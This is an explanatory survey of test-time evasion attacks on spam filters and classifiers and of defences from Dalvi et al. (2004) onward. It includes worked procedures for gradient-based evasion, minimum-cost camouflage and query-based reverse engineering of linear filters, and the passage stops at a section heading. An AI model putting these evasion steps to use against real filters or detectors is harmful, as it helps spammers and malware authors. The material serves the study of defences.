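# Evasion attacks at test time and adversarial training as a defence, from Dalvi et al. (2004) to ensemble adversarial training

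## Learned classifiers and the attacker who acts after training

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer, without changing the classifier itself. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it passes a mail filter, or someone might alter the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier misidentify the object. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them.

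Work on evasion took shape around spam filters in 2004 and had reached malware detectors and image classifiers by 2013. Its vocabulary developed in several research communities and still varies between them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out to standardise it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment in November, which concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI models that take actions through software tools. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

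### A filter with two features

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. The rule works on features, which are numbers that describe the input. Take a toy spam filter with two of them: x₁ counts the sales words in a message ("free", "winner"), and x₂ counts words that are common in the recipient's ordinary correspondence. The filter computes a score,

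s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1,

and marks the message as spam if the score reaches a threshold, here 0. A message with two sales words and one ordinary word, x = (2, 1), scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and goes to the spam folder.

The numbers 2, −1 and −1 in the formula are the filter's parameters. In a learned classifier, a training algorithm rather than a person sets the parameters, using correctly labelled examples, during a period called training time. The developer then fixes the parameters and uses the classifier on new, unlabelled inputs. NIST calls this second period the deployment stage, but researchers mostly call it test time.

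To find good parameters, the algorithm uses a loss, which measures how wrong the filter is on a given message. A standard loss first turns the score s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.88 for a score of 2. If the message is spam, the loss is −ln p, or 0.13. If it is legitimate, the loss is −ln(1 − p), or 2.13, which is higher because the filter was confidently wrong. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

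The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Training uses the slopes with respect to the parameters, but an attacker can use the slopes with respect to the input. For the message (2, 1) with the label "spam", that gradient is (p − 1) × (2, −1) = (−0.24, +0.12). The signs show that the loss rises when the message has fewer sales words or more ordinary words, so the spammer deletes one sales word and adds one ordinary word. The new message, (1, 2), has a score of −1 and a loss of 1.31, and it reaches the inbox.

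Training and evasion thus both use the gradient of the loss. The developer holds the messages fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the message to raise it. In both cases, the gradient describes the loss only close to the point where it is computed. Here, the gradient predicts that the spammer's two edits will raise the loss by 0.36, but the actual rise is 1.19.

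Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which replace the single weighted sum with layers of many weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinear function between layers. The features are usually the raw pixel values. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Although it may have millions of parameters, anyone who has them can compute the gradient with respect to the input in one backward pass through the layers.

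### Two kinds of error

A spam filter can put a legitimate message in the spam folder (a false positive) or let spam into the inbox (a false negative). These errors are rarely equally harmful. A stray advertisement takes a few seconds to delete, but a user may never discover a lost job offer. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (a conference paper that shares its title with the NIST report), point out that a user whose filter blocks many legitimate messages is likely to switch it off, and will then see all the spam. SpamBayes, the filter they studied, compares each message's score with two thresholds and labels messages that fall between them "unsure".

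False negatives are much more harmful in malware detection than in mail filtering, because a single one may give an intruder control of a computer. False positives still matter because clean files are so common. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of a million harmless files blocks a thousand of them. Vassilev and colleagues write that anomaly detection in cybersecurity is particularly difficult because it needs very low false negative rates together with low false positive rates, and that trying to meet such demands together makes models more susceptible to attack.

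The toy filter gives some idea of why. Suppose its operator raises the threshold from 0 to 1 to protect legitimate mail. Under the old threshold, deleting one sales word from the message (2, 1) did not get it past the filter, because the result, (1, 1), scores exactly 0 and still counts as spam. Under the new threshold, the same deletion succeeds. Raising the threshold to avoid false positives therefore reduces how much a spammer has to change a message.

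### Evasion and poisoning

Poisoning attacks tamper with the training process, usually by inserting or altering training data, while evasion attacks leave the training data untouched. Huang and colleagues use older names for the same distinction, "causative" for attacks that influence training and "exploratory" for attacks that do not. In a poisoning attack from their work on SpamBayes, the attacker mails the victim messages that contain a whole dictionary of words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. In their experiments on a training set of 10,000 messages, the attack did heavy damage with attack mail making up no more than a tenth of the data.

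To evade the same filter, the spammer instead disguises the words that give a message away, or pads it with innocent ones, and hopes that this particular message gets through. Huang and colleagues found that the known attacks on spam filters in actual use tended to be evasion attacks.

The boundary between training-time and test-time attacks is less clear in practice. Operators retrain spam filters periodically on recent mail, so an evasive message may later become training data. Some attacks also need both kinds of access. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger an error. Research on evasion sets these complications aside by assuming that the parameters are fixed before the attacker acts.

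### What a description of an attack must state

The claim that a classifier resists evasion has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attacker. Security researchers call this specification a threat model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sets out one that covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Capability consists of the permitted kinds of change and, where size matters, a budget for the amount of change.

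An attacker's goal can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, such as a speed limit label for a stop sign. With only two classes, as in spam filtering, the two goals are the same. Biggio and Roli warn that "targeted" has another meaning in the older security literature, where it describes an attack on particular victims or inputs.

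An attacker may know any combination of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the target model's parameters, and black-box otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues instead use "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for minimal or no knowledge, and "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its parameters.

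Researchers study white-box attackers because they represent the worst case, even though few companies publish their spam filters. According to Biggio and Roli, white-box tests give empirical upper bounds on how far an attack can degrade a system. This holds only if the tester's attack is close to the strongest possible, because a weak attack may fail on a model that a better one would defeat.

Some black-box attackers can query the target, meaning they can submit inputs and observe the answers. If the target returns a score or probability, the attacker can estimate the gradient from changes in that score. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the points where the label changes. The main burden in both cases is the number of queries, which Vassilev and colleagues put at typically under 1,000 for recent methods. An attacker who cannot query the target usually attacks a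 model of their own, called a surrogate, and hopes the result will transfer to the target.

Biggio and Roli object to saying that this attacker has "zero knowledge", because anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and must have some idea of its features. Their example is a detector that runs each program and monitors its behaviour. Adding code that never executes has no effect on this detector, so an attacker who does not know which kind of detector is in place may waste every attempt.

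Evasive malware must still work as malware, and evasive spam must still be readable. An attacker may therefore be able to add to a file but not delete from it, or to alter only some features. Images have fewer such constraints, because almost any small change to pixel values yields another valid image. This difference is a large part of why methods from image research do not carry over directly to security. Vassilev and colleagues describe two network security studies in which attacks from continuous domains produced infeasible examples, with feature values that met none of the constraints on real network traffic.

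**Budget.** The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. To state it, one needs a way to measure the size of a change, and a norm is such a measure. Suppose a spammer deletes one sales word and adds two ordinary words. The change is the vector δ = (−1, +2), and three norms give it three different sizes:

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (−1, +2) |
|---|---|---|
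| ℓ1 | add up the absolute changes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| ℓ2 | take the square root of the sum of squares (ordinary distance) | √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest absolute change to any one feature | 2 |

The choice of norm can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the spammer with the message (2, 1) has a budget of ε = 1. Under ℓ∞ each feature may move by 1, so the spammer can delete a sales word and add an ordinary one, which lowers the score from 2 to −1. Under ℓ1 the two changes share the budget. The spammer does best by deleting one sales word, but that lowers the score only to 0, and the filter still catches the message. Under ℓ2 the best change is (−0.89, +0.45), which lowers the score to −0.24. This would evade the filter if word counts could change by fractions, as pixel brightness can.

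The gap between norms becomes very large in images. If the attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, all three norms equal 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the faint change to the whole image but not the single white pixel, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 does the reverse.

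A norm only approximates what people care about, which is whether the input still means the same thing. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be an enormous change in every one of these norms, yet no viewer would notice. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within the budget. Vassilev and colleagues recount an examination of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients. Still, a norm and a budget define a precise question, so different researchers can test different models and get comparable answers.

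### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. If the test examples come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will meet later, this accuracy is a fair estimate of future performance. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing inputs based on how the trained classifier behaves on them, which played no part in the choice of test examples. Huang and colleagues count a stationary data distribution, meaning that the data's statistical properties stay the same over time, among the assumptions that adversaries frequently try to break.

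Suppose filter A is the one above, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and filter B uses the score 3x₁ − 2, which ignores ordinary words. The test set consists of 100 spam messages at (2, 1) and 100 legitimate ones at (0, 2). Both filters label all 200 correctly, so the test results can't distinguish them. If spammers can then change each feature by up to 1, they can move every spam message to (1, 2), where filter A gives a score of −1 and filter B a score of 1. Filter A then catches none of the spam, while filter B still catches all of it.

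Filter B's resistance comes with a drawback that the test set doesn't show either: it blocks some legitimate messages that filter A accepts. A legitimate message with one sales word and three ordinary ones, (1, 3), passes filter A with a score of −2, but filter B sends it to the spam folder. Real classifiers have a similar trade-off. Vassilev and colleagues describe accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance, and report that systems optimised for one tend to do less well on the other.

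Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unmodified inputs, and robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a stated attack with a stated budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count an input as correct only if no permitted change could cause an error. One can check this by hand for the toy filters, but a large neural network has far too many possible changes to try. In practice, the tester runs an attack and counts the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The resulting figure can be too high but not too low, since a better attack might have found an error that this one missed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against relatively weak attackers and later failed against more powerful ones.

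## Dalvi et al. (2004): spam filtering as a game

By the early 2000s, spammers had learned to pad their mail with innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers rebuilt their filters by hand to catch each trick, and spammers then moved on to another. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to automate part of this rebuilding. Existing methods for data that drift over time did not let the drift depend on the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues therefore described filtering as a game, worked out the spammer's best disguise for each message, and built a filter that takes the disguise into account.

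### The players and their payoffs

One player operates the filter and chooses a rule C that labels each message as spam or legitimate. The other player, the spammer, chooses a plan A that turns each spam message x into A(x), which may equal x. The spammer cannot alter legitimate messages.

The operator's payoff depends on the label the filter assigns and the message's true class. In the experiments, the payoff was 1 for a correct label, −1 for a missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for a blocked legitimate message. The model also subtracts an amount for each feature the operator chooses to measure. This amount is negligible for email but matters in fields such as counter-terrorism.

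The spammer earned 20 for each spam message that reached an inbox and paid for every change, such as 1 per added word. These costs reflect the risk that a heavily rewritten advertisement may no longer sell anything. They act like a perturbation budget, except that the limit comes from the spammer's profit, since a disguise is worth using only if it costs less than 20.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a simplified game where each disguise either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Even in that game, finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player knows. In general, there are also too many strategies to search. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to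 label them, and the best general algorithms then known took time exponential in the number of labellings. Dalvi and colleagues also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, and that the theory does not cover how to play against one who doesn't.

They solved a game of one round instead. The operator trains an ordinary filter as if spammers never reacted, the spammer disguises mail to get past it, and the operator then replies once. The solution rests on five assumptions:

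1. Each player knows the other's payoffs and costs, and the spammer knows the trained filter completely.
2. The spammer believes that the operator is unaware of any disguise, and so attacks the ordinary filter.
3. The operator assumes that the spammer uses the best available disguise.
4. The training data contain no disguised mail.
5. Every real change costs something, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value.

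The first two matter most because they let the operator calculate exactly what the spammer will send, while the spammer, who knows everything else about the operator, does not expect the operator to adapt.

### The spammer's move

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, which treats the features of a message as independent once the class is known. Each feature therefore adds a separate term to the log-odds of spam, the logarithm of P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x). The presence of a word that appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail adds ln 20, or about 3.0. The presence of a word that appears in 1 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail subtracts ln 10, or about 2.3.

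The operator should block a message only when blocking has the higher expected payoff. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, this happens when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, a probability of 85 percent. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the required probability to 98 percent and 99.8 percent. The gap of a message is its log-odds of being spam minus the logarithm of the threshold odds, and the filter blocks the message if the gap is above zero.

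To get a blocked message through, the spammer has to bring its gap down to zero or below. Each possible change has a gain, which is the amount it takes off the log-odds, and a cost. The spammer's problem is to

minimise the total cost of the chosen changes, subject to total gain ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each change is either made or not made. Dalvi and colleagues call its solution the minimum-cost camouflage of the message. If the camouflage costs less than a delivery is worth, the spammer uses it, and otherwise leaves the message alone.

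Choosing the changes with the most gain per unit of cost does not always give the lowest total cost. Suppose a message has a gap of 3 and the spammer can make three changes: A and B each have a gain of 2 and a cost of 2, and C has a gain of 3 and a cost of 3.5. A and B each have a gain of 1 per unit of cost, compared with 0.86 for C. A spammer who goes by this ratio picks A, still has a gap of 1, and adds B, for a total cost of 4. C alone would have closed the gap at a cost of 3.5.

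The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. For each number of units w, the algorithm finds the lowest-cost way to gain at least w with the first change alone, then with the first two, and so on. At each step it compares skipping the new change with making it and looking up the lowest-cost way to gain the remaining units from the earlier changes.

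| Changes available | Cheapest gain of 1 | Cheapest gain of 2 | Cheapest gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | impossible |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

The last entry is the smaller of 4 (skip C) and 3.5 (use C, with nothing left to gain). Running time grows with the gap in rounded units multiplied by the number of values the features can take, and finer rounding makes the answer as precise as the spammer likes. When every change has the same cost, such as 1 per added word, the shortcut works and the spammer adds the most innocent words first.

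### The operator's reply

Disguise changes only one of the quantities in the operator's calculation, the probability of seeing a given message x′ if the sender is a spammer. In place of P(x′ | spam), the operator now needs

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The sum covers all the spam that the spammer would have turned into x′, along with x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged.

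Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and x′ has a probability of 0.005 among undisguised spam and 0.001 among legitimate mail. The odds that x′ is spam are 5 to 1, just under the threshold of 5.5, so the ordinary filter accepts it. Now suppose two other spam messages, with probabilities 0.002 and 0.001, would both become x′ after their easiest disguise. Adding these raises the probability of x′ among spam to 0.008 and the odds to 8 to 1, so the operator blocks the message.

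Because every change to a message has a cost, the spammer makes only the changes needed to get it past the filter. Undoing any single change in a minimum-cost camouflage must therefore push the message back over the threshold and get it blocked. If no single reversal would get a message blocked, it cannot be camouflaged, and the operator can judge it as before.

Computing the sum exactly may still involve an enormous number of original messages. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the minimum-cost disguise of some message, it is also the minimum-cost disguise of every message partway between the two. The operator can therefore start with the messages one change away from x′. Their probabilities give a lower bound on the sum, and this bound worked well enough in the experiments.

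The same formula can also lead the operator to accept a message that looks like spam as legitimate. If a spammer could have disguised x′ for less than 20, then P_A(x′ | spam) is zero, because the assumed spammer would never have sent it in that form.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. They simulated three kinds of spammer. The first could add up to 20 words, and the second could add words totalling up to 200 characters. The third could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. Each cell below gives the number of missed spam messages, then the number of blocked legitimate ones.

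| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Ordinary, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Aware, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Ordinary, added characters | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Aware, added characters | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Ordinary, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
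| Aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the aware filter recovered almost all of the loss. Replacing words with synonyms hurt the ordinary filter less, but the aware filter recovered less of the loss. On a second collection of 1,431 emails, more than half of them spam, the attacks pushed the ordinary filter's average payoff below zero, while the aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

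The simulated spammer played exactly the strategy that the operator had assumed, so these figures measure the value of a correct prediction. A wrong prediction could let a lot of spam through. At a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter catches 387 of the 481 spam messages when none are disguised. The added-words attack got all 387 through, so each has a disguise that its sender would find worth using. By the formula, the aware filter would therefore accept all 387 if their senders left them unaltered. It blocks less legitimate mail for the same reason. As Dalvi and colleagues explain, the spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the filter now accepts legitimate messages that merely look like spam.

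### Why the repeated game oscillates

In reality the spammer would notice the new filter and adapt. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this for the added-words attack. As a simplification, in each round the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and attacks that model. The operator then responds with the same method as before. The aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the operator's average payoff alternated between two values.

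The spammer prefers to add the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail. Once those words are common in spam, a model trained on that round's mail no longer treats them as evidence that a message is legitimate, and the spammer switches to other words. The original words then disappear from spam, the next model treats them as evidence of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to them.

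Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that a similar cycle can occur with a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ budget. For example, suppose a feature averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the averages to −0.2 and +0.2. A classifier retrained on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original data the other way, to +0.8 and −0.8, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough of these weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training never converges.

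The game that Balcan and colleagues studied does have an equilibrium, in which the classifier gives such features no weight. The cycle comes from training each classifier only against the attack on the previous one.

### Testing the assumptions

Dalvi and colleagues conceded that players are unlikely to know each other's parameters, but thought each could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who must learn about the filter by querying it. The operator's knowledge of the spammer is just as doubtful, and the 387 messages above show how much depends on it.

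Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, keep the structure of the operator's reply but no longer assume the operator is certain which disguise the spammer will choose. They multiply each term in the sum by the probability that the spammer would choose that disguise. In the earlier example, the two disguised messages added 0.003 to the probability of x′. If the operator gives each disguise only a 10 percent chance of being used, the two messages add 0.0003, the odds come to 5.3, and the message gets through. The weights also allow for undisguised spam, so a message no longer passes merely because it looks too much like spam.

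To estimate these probabilities, Naveiro and colleagues repeatedly draw the spammer's payoffs and beliefs at random, compute the best attack for each draw, and count how often each attack comes up. But the spammer's choice depends on how they expect the filter to label the result, which depends in turn on what they think the operator believes about them, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest following this chain only until the operator has no more information to add.

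The second assumption, that the spammer expects no reply, limits each player to a single adaptation, as Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. They computed all the Nash equilibria of a related game in which the attacker weighs the reward from an attack against the loss from being detected. The defender has to choose at random among several classifiers, each of which flags behaviour whose reward to an attacker exceeds some threshold. The attacker imitates only the forms of normal behaviour that bring the greatest reward. Randomising prevents a cycle of adaptations because the attacker no longer knows which classifier will apply, and so has no fixed target to adapt to.

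### Minimising the worst-case loss

A defender can also avoid estimating the attacker's payoffs by preparing for the most harmful change within a stated limit. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, took this approach for an attacker who may delete up to K features from each input, such as K words from an email. In the notation of later work, the general form of their objective is

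min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, (x, y) is a training input with its correct label, L is the loss, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. In the expression in brackets, the attacker looks for the change to this input that raises the loss most, given these parameters. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for parameters that keep those worst losses small on average. Researchers call this a min-max objective.

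The two toy filters from the previous section show how min-max training ranks classifiers. On the spam message (2, 1), filter A has a loss of 0.13 and filter B a loss of 0.02. At (1, 2), the worst case under an ℓ∞ budget of 1, A's loss is 1.31 and B's is 0.31. Ordinary training compares the losses on the original message, and min-max training compares the worst-case losses.

The order of the two steps matters because the attacker's change depends on θ. When the developer considers different parameters, the attack changes with them. In the cycle that Balcan and colleagues analysed, the developer instead trains against fixed changes computed for the old parameters. For linear classifiers, a simple formula gives the worst change, and Balcan and colleagues showed that putting this formula into the training objective produces a classifier that ignores the weak features.

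The min-max objective makes the game zero-sum, so one player's loss is the other's gain. The attacker has no costs or profits, only a limit. To train against this attacker, the developer has to solve the inner maximisation. Globerson and Roweis could solve it exactly for deletion with a linear classifier, because the worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. They built this solution into a single quadratic program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. Neural networks have no such exact solution, and Madry and colleagues (2017) later approximated the inner step with an iterative attack.

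Globerson and Roweis compared their classifier with a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. With 50 training emails from the SpamBase collection, their classifier made fewer errors even when no words were missing. On one author's mail, it did better until about 20 of the 185 features were missing, after which both did no better than always guessing the more common class. It had a similar advantage on handwritten digits, but the missing pixels in those tests were random, and Globerson and Roweis chose K using held-out images that had lost pixels in the same way. The results are more direct evidence that the method handles missing data than that it resists an attacker who chooses what to delete.

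### Stackelberg and Nash prediction games

Preparing for the worst case may protect against an opponent who does not exist. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. They went back to separate payoffs, and to a game in which the operator moves first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds after seeing it. Here the operator publishes the filter's weights w, and a single player who stands for all senders of mail then changes the messages to suit. The operator solves

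min over w of the filter's cost on D*(w),

where D*(w) is the changed mail that minimises the senders' own cost, including the cost of making changes. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the operator plans for the one that hurts the filter most. The min-max objective is the special case in which the senders care only about raising the filter's loss.

A bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another, is NP-hard even when every cost function is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a tractable case by letting the senders move messages freely in feature space, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The senders' best response is then to shift each message along the direction of the weight vector w, and a standard solver can find at least a locally optimal filter. If the senders' loss is also proportional to the score, the game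 reduces to an existing kind of SVM with a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail, which makes sense because the spam is what will move.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the case where the filter's operator and the senders act without seeing each other's move. Playing a Nash equilibrium is sensible here only if it is unique. If there were two, the operator might play one and the senders the other, and both could do arbitrarily badly. Kanzow had found a flaw in the proof of an earlier uniqueness theorem by Brückner and Scheffer, so the three derived new conditions. In the simplest case, these require the strength of the filter's penalty on large weights, multiplied by the strength of the senders' penalty on changes, to be at least 1. In experiments, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when this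 product was a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or a sixteenth, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

They measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and has a maximum of 1. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they made their equilibrium changes. The Nash version scored 0.924 and 0.925 under the same conditions. Robustness lowered the score on unmodified mail by about 0.03, though on a mailing-list collection the drop was only 0.003. The changes in this test were the senders' best response to the Nash filter, so an attack aimed at ordinary logistic regression might have lowered its score more.

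Both papers also trained filters on 400 old emails and tested them on real mail that arrived later, in some cases years later, which is a harder test of the model than simulated spam. In the 2011 comparison, the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss significantly beat an ordinary SVM in 69 trials and lost in 6. Against the worst-case version of the same game, it won 48 and lost 9, which supports the argument that worst-case play is too pessimistic for spam. Against the Nash filter, it won 16 and lost 14. On a collection that covered only a few months, the methods did about equally well, and their advantage elsewhere shrank as the training set grew. Later mail also differs from earlier mail for reasons unrelated to filters, so these tests cannot separate resistance to spammers from resistance to ordinary change.

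Knowing the opponent remained a problem. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the senders' cost of making changes from the most recent training mail, but found that the cost value had almost no effect on performance on that mail, although it did affect performance on later mail. They eventually fixed it at a value that had worked well across many settings.

Researchers have continued to study these games, mostly how to solve them. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, applied a faster method to the 2011 game and trained filters on one mail collection at a time. With one common loss function and training on Ling-Spam, their method averaged 75.0 percent accuracy over four collections, against 57.1 percent for ordinary training and 64.6 percent for the 2011 solver. The new version also measured changes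 to a message differently, so the algorithm may not explain all of the improvement. When training and test mail both came from the 2007 collection, ordinary training did better, at 97.7 percent against 93.7. None of these tests included a spammer who responded to the filter.

Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, extended the approach to models that predict a number, without assuming that the adversary has a unique best response. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) is about finding the best solution overall, instead of a local one, for linear models with squared losses, where the bilevel problem is still NP-hard in general. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the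 data they later receive.

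## Lowd and Meek (2005): evading a filter by querying it

Lowd and Meek objected to the 2004 game because real spammers can rarely read a filter's weights and have to learn about it by guessing, observing and experimenting. A spammer can, for example, open an account with a mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek showed that when a filter compares a weighted sum with a threshold, such experiments bring the spammer very close to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter.

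### The reverse-engineering problem

Lowd and Meek named the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks (a positive instance) and one that it accepts (a negative instance). The attacker knows which features the filter uses but not their weights, and can submit any combination of feature values. Each submission, called a membership query, reveals only whether the filter blocks it.

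The attacker also has an ideal message xᵃ, such as the advertisement that sells best, and a cost function for departures from it:

a(x) = the sum over all features i of aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, so this is the ℓ1 norm with a separate weight for each feature. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would have a higher cost than removing most other words.

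The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds an accepted message at that cost within a limited number of queries. This number may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting messages. The family is ACRE k-learnable if, under the same query limit, the algorithm finds an accepted message that costs at most k times the minimum.

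The attacker therefore needs only one good message rather than a copy of the classifier. Even so, finding that message can take too many queries to be practical. Suppose a filter accepts exactly two messages, and the attacker knows only the less desirable one. Each query rules out only one candidate for the other, and the number of candidates doubles with every yes-or-no feature.

### Features that can take any value

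A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, is much easier to attack. The gap is again the distance between a message's score and the threshold. If features can take any value, the attack has four steps:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted message. At some point the label must flip. The messages just before and after the flip form a sign witness: they differ in one feature, and the direction of the change shows whether its weight is positive or negative.
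2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is only just accepted, then move it one more unit in the same direction. The gap now equals roughly one unit of this feature's weight.
3. From there, move each other feature until the filter blocks the message again. A feature that has to move half a unit has twice the weight of the first feature.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, by just enough to get it accepted.

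Suppose the weights are (2, 1, 4), the costs per unit are (1, 1, 4), and the ideal message has a gap of 6. If the sign witness is for feature 1, step 2 leaves the score 2 below the threshold. Raising either feature 2 by 2 units or feature 3 by half a unit then makes the filter block the message. The attacker correctly concludes that the weights are in the proportion 1 : ½ : 2, which is enough to rank the ratios.

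| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight-to-cost ratio | Units needed to close the gap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

Feature 3 has the largest weight, but its cost is too high for it to be the best choice. Combining features doesn't help, because closing any part of the gap with feature 2 or 3 costs twice as much as closing it with feature 1. Going by the ratio could mislead the spammer in the 2004 game, who had to make each change in full or not at all. It works here because the attacker can stop exactly at the threshold.

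The searches find the weights only approximately, but the attacker can make the error as small as they like. Lowd and Meek proved that the final cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum for any chosen ε, and that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Here ε is an accuracy, not a perturbation budget.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the attacker does not need to learn the weights. The attacker picks a total cost and tries changing one feature at a time by as much as that cost allows. In the example, a cost of 4 lowers the score by 8, 4 or 4, so the change to feature 1 gets through and the attacker can drop the other two. A cost of 2 lowers it by at most 4, and every attempt fails. The minimum cost therefore lies between 2 and 4, and further searching narrows it to 3.

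This takes fewer queries than estimating the weights, and it works on curved boundaries too if the blocked region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If every single-feature change at a given cost fails, convexity guarantees that every combination of changes with the same total cost also fails. However, the result depends on the ℓ1 cost. Nelson and colleagues proved that for ℓ2 distance, any method may need exponentially more queries as the number of features grows.

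### Words that are present or absent

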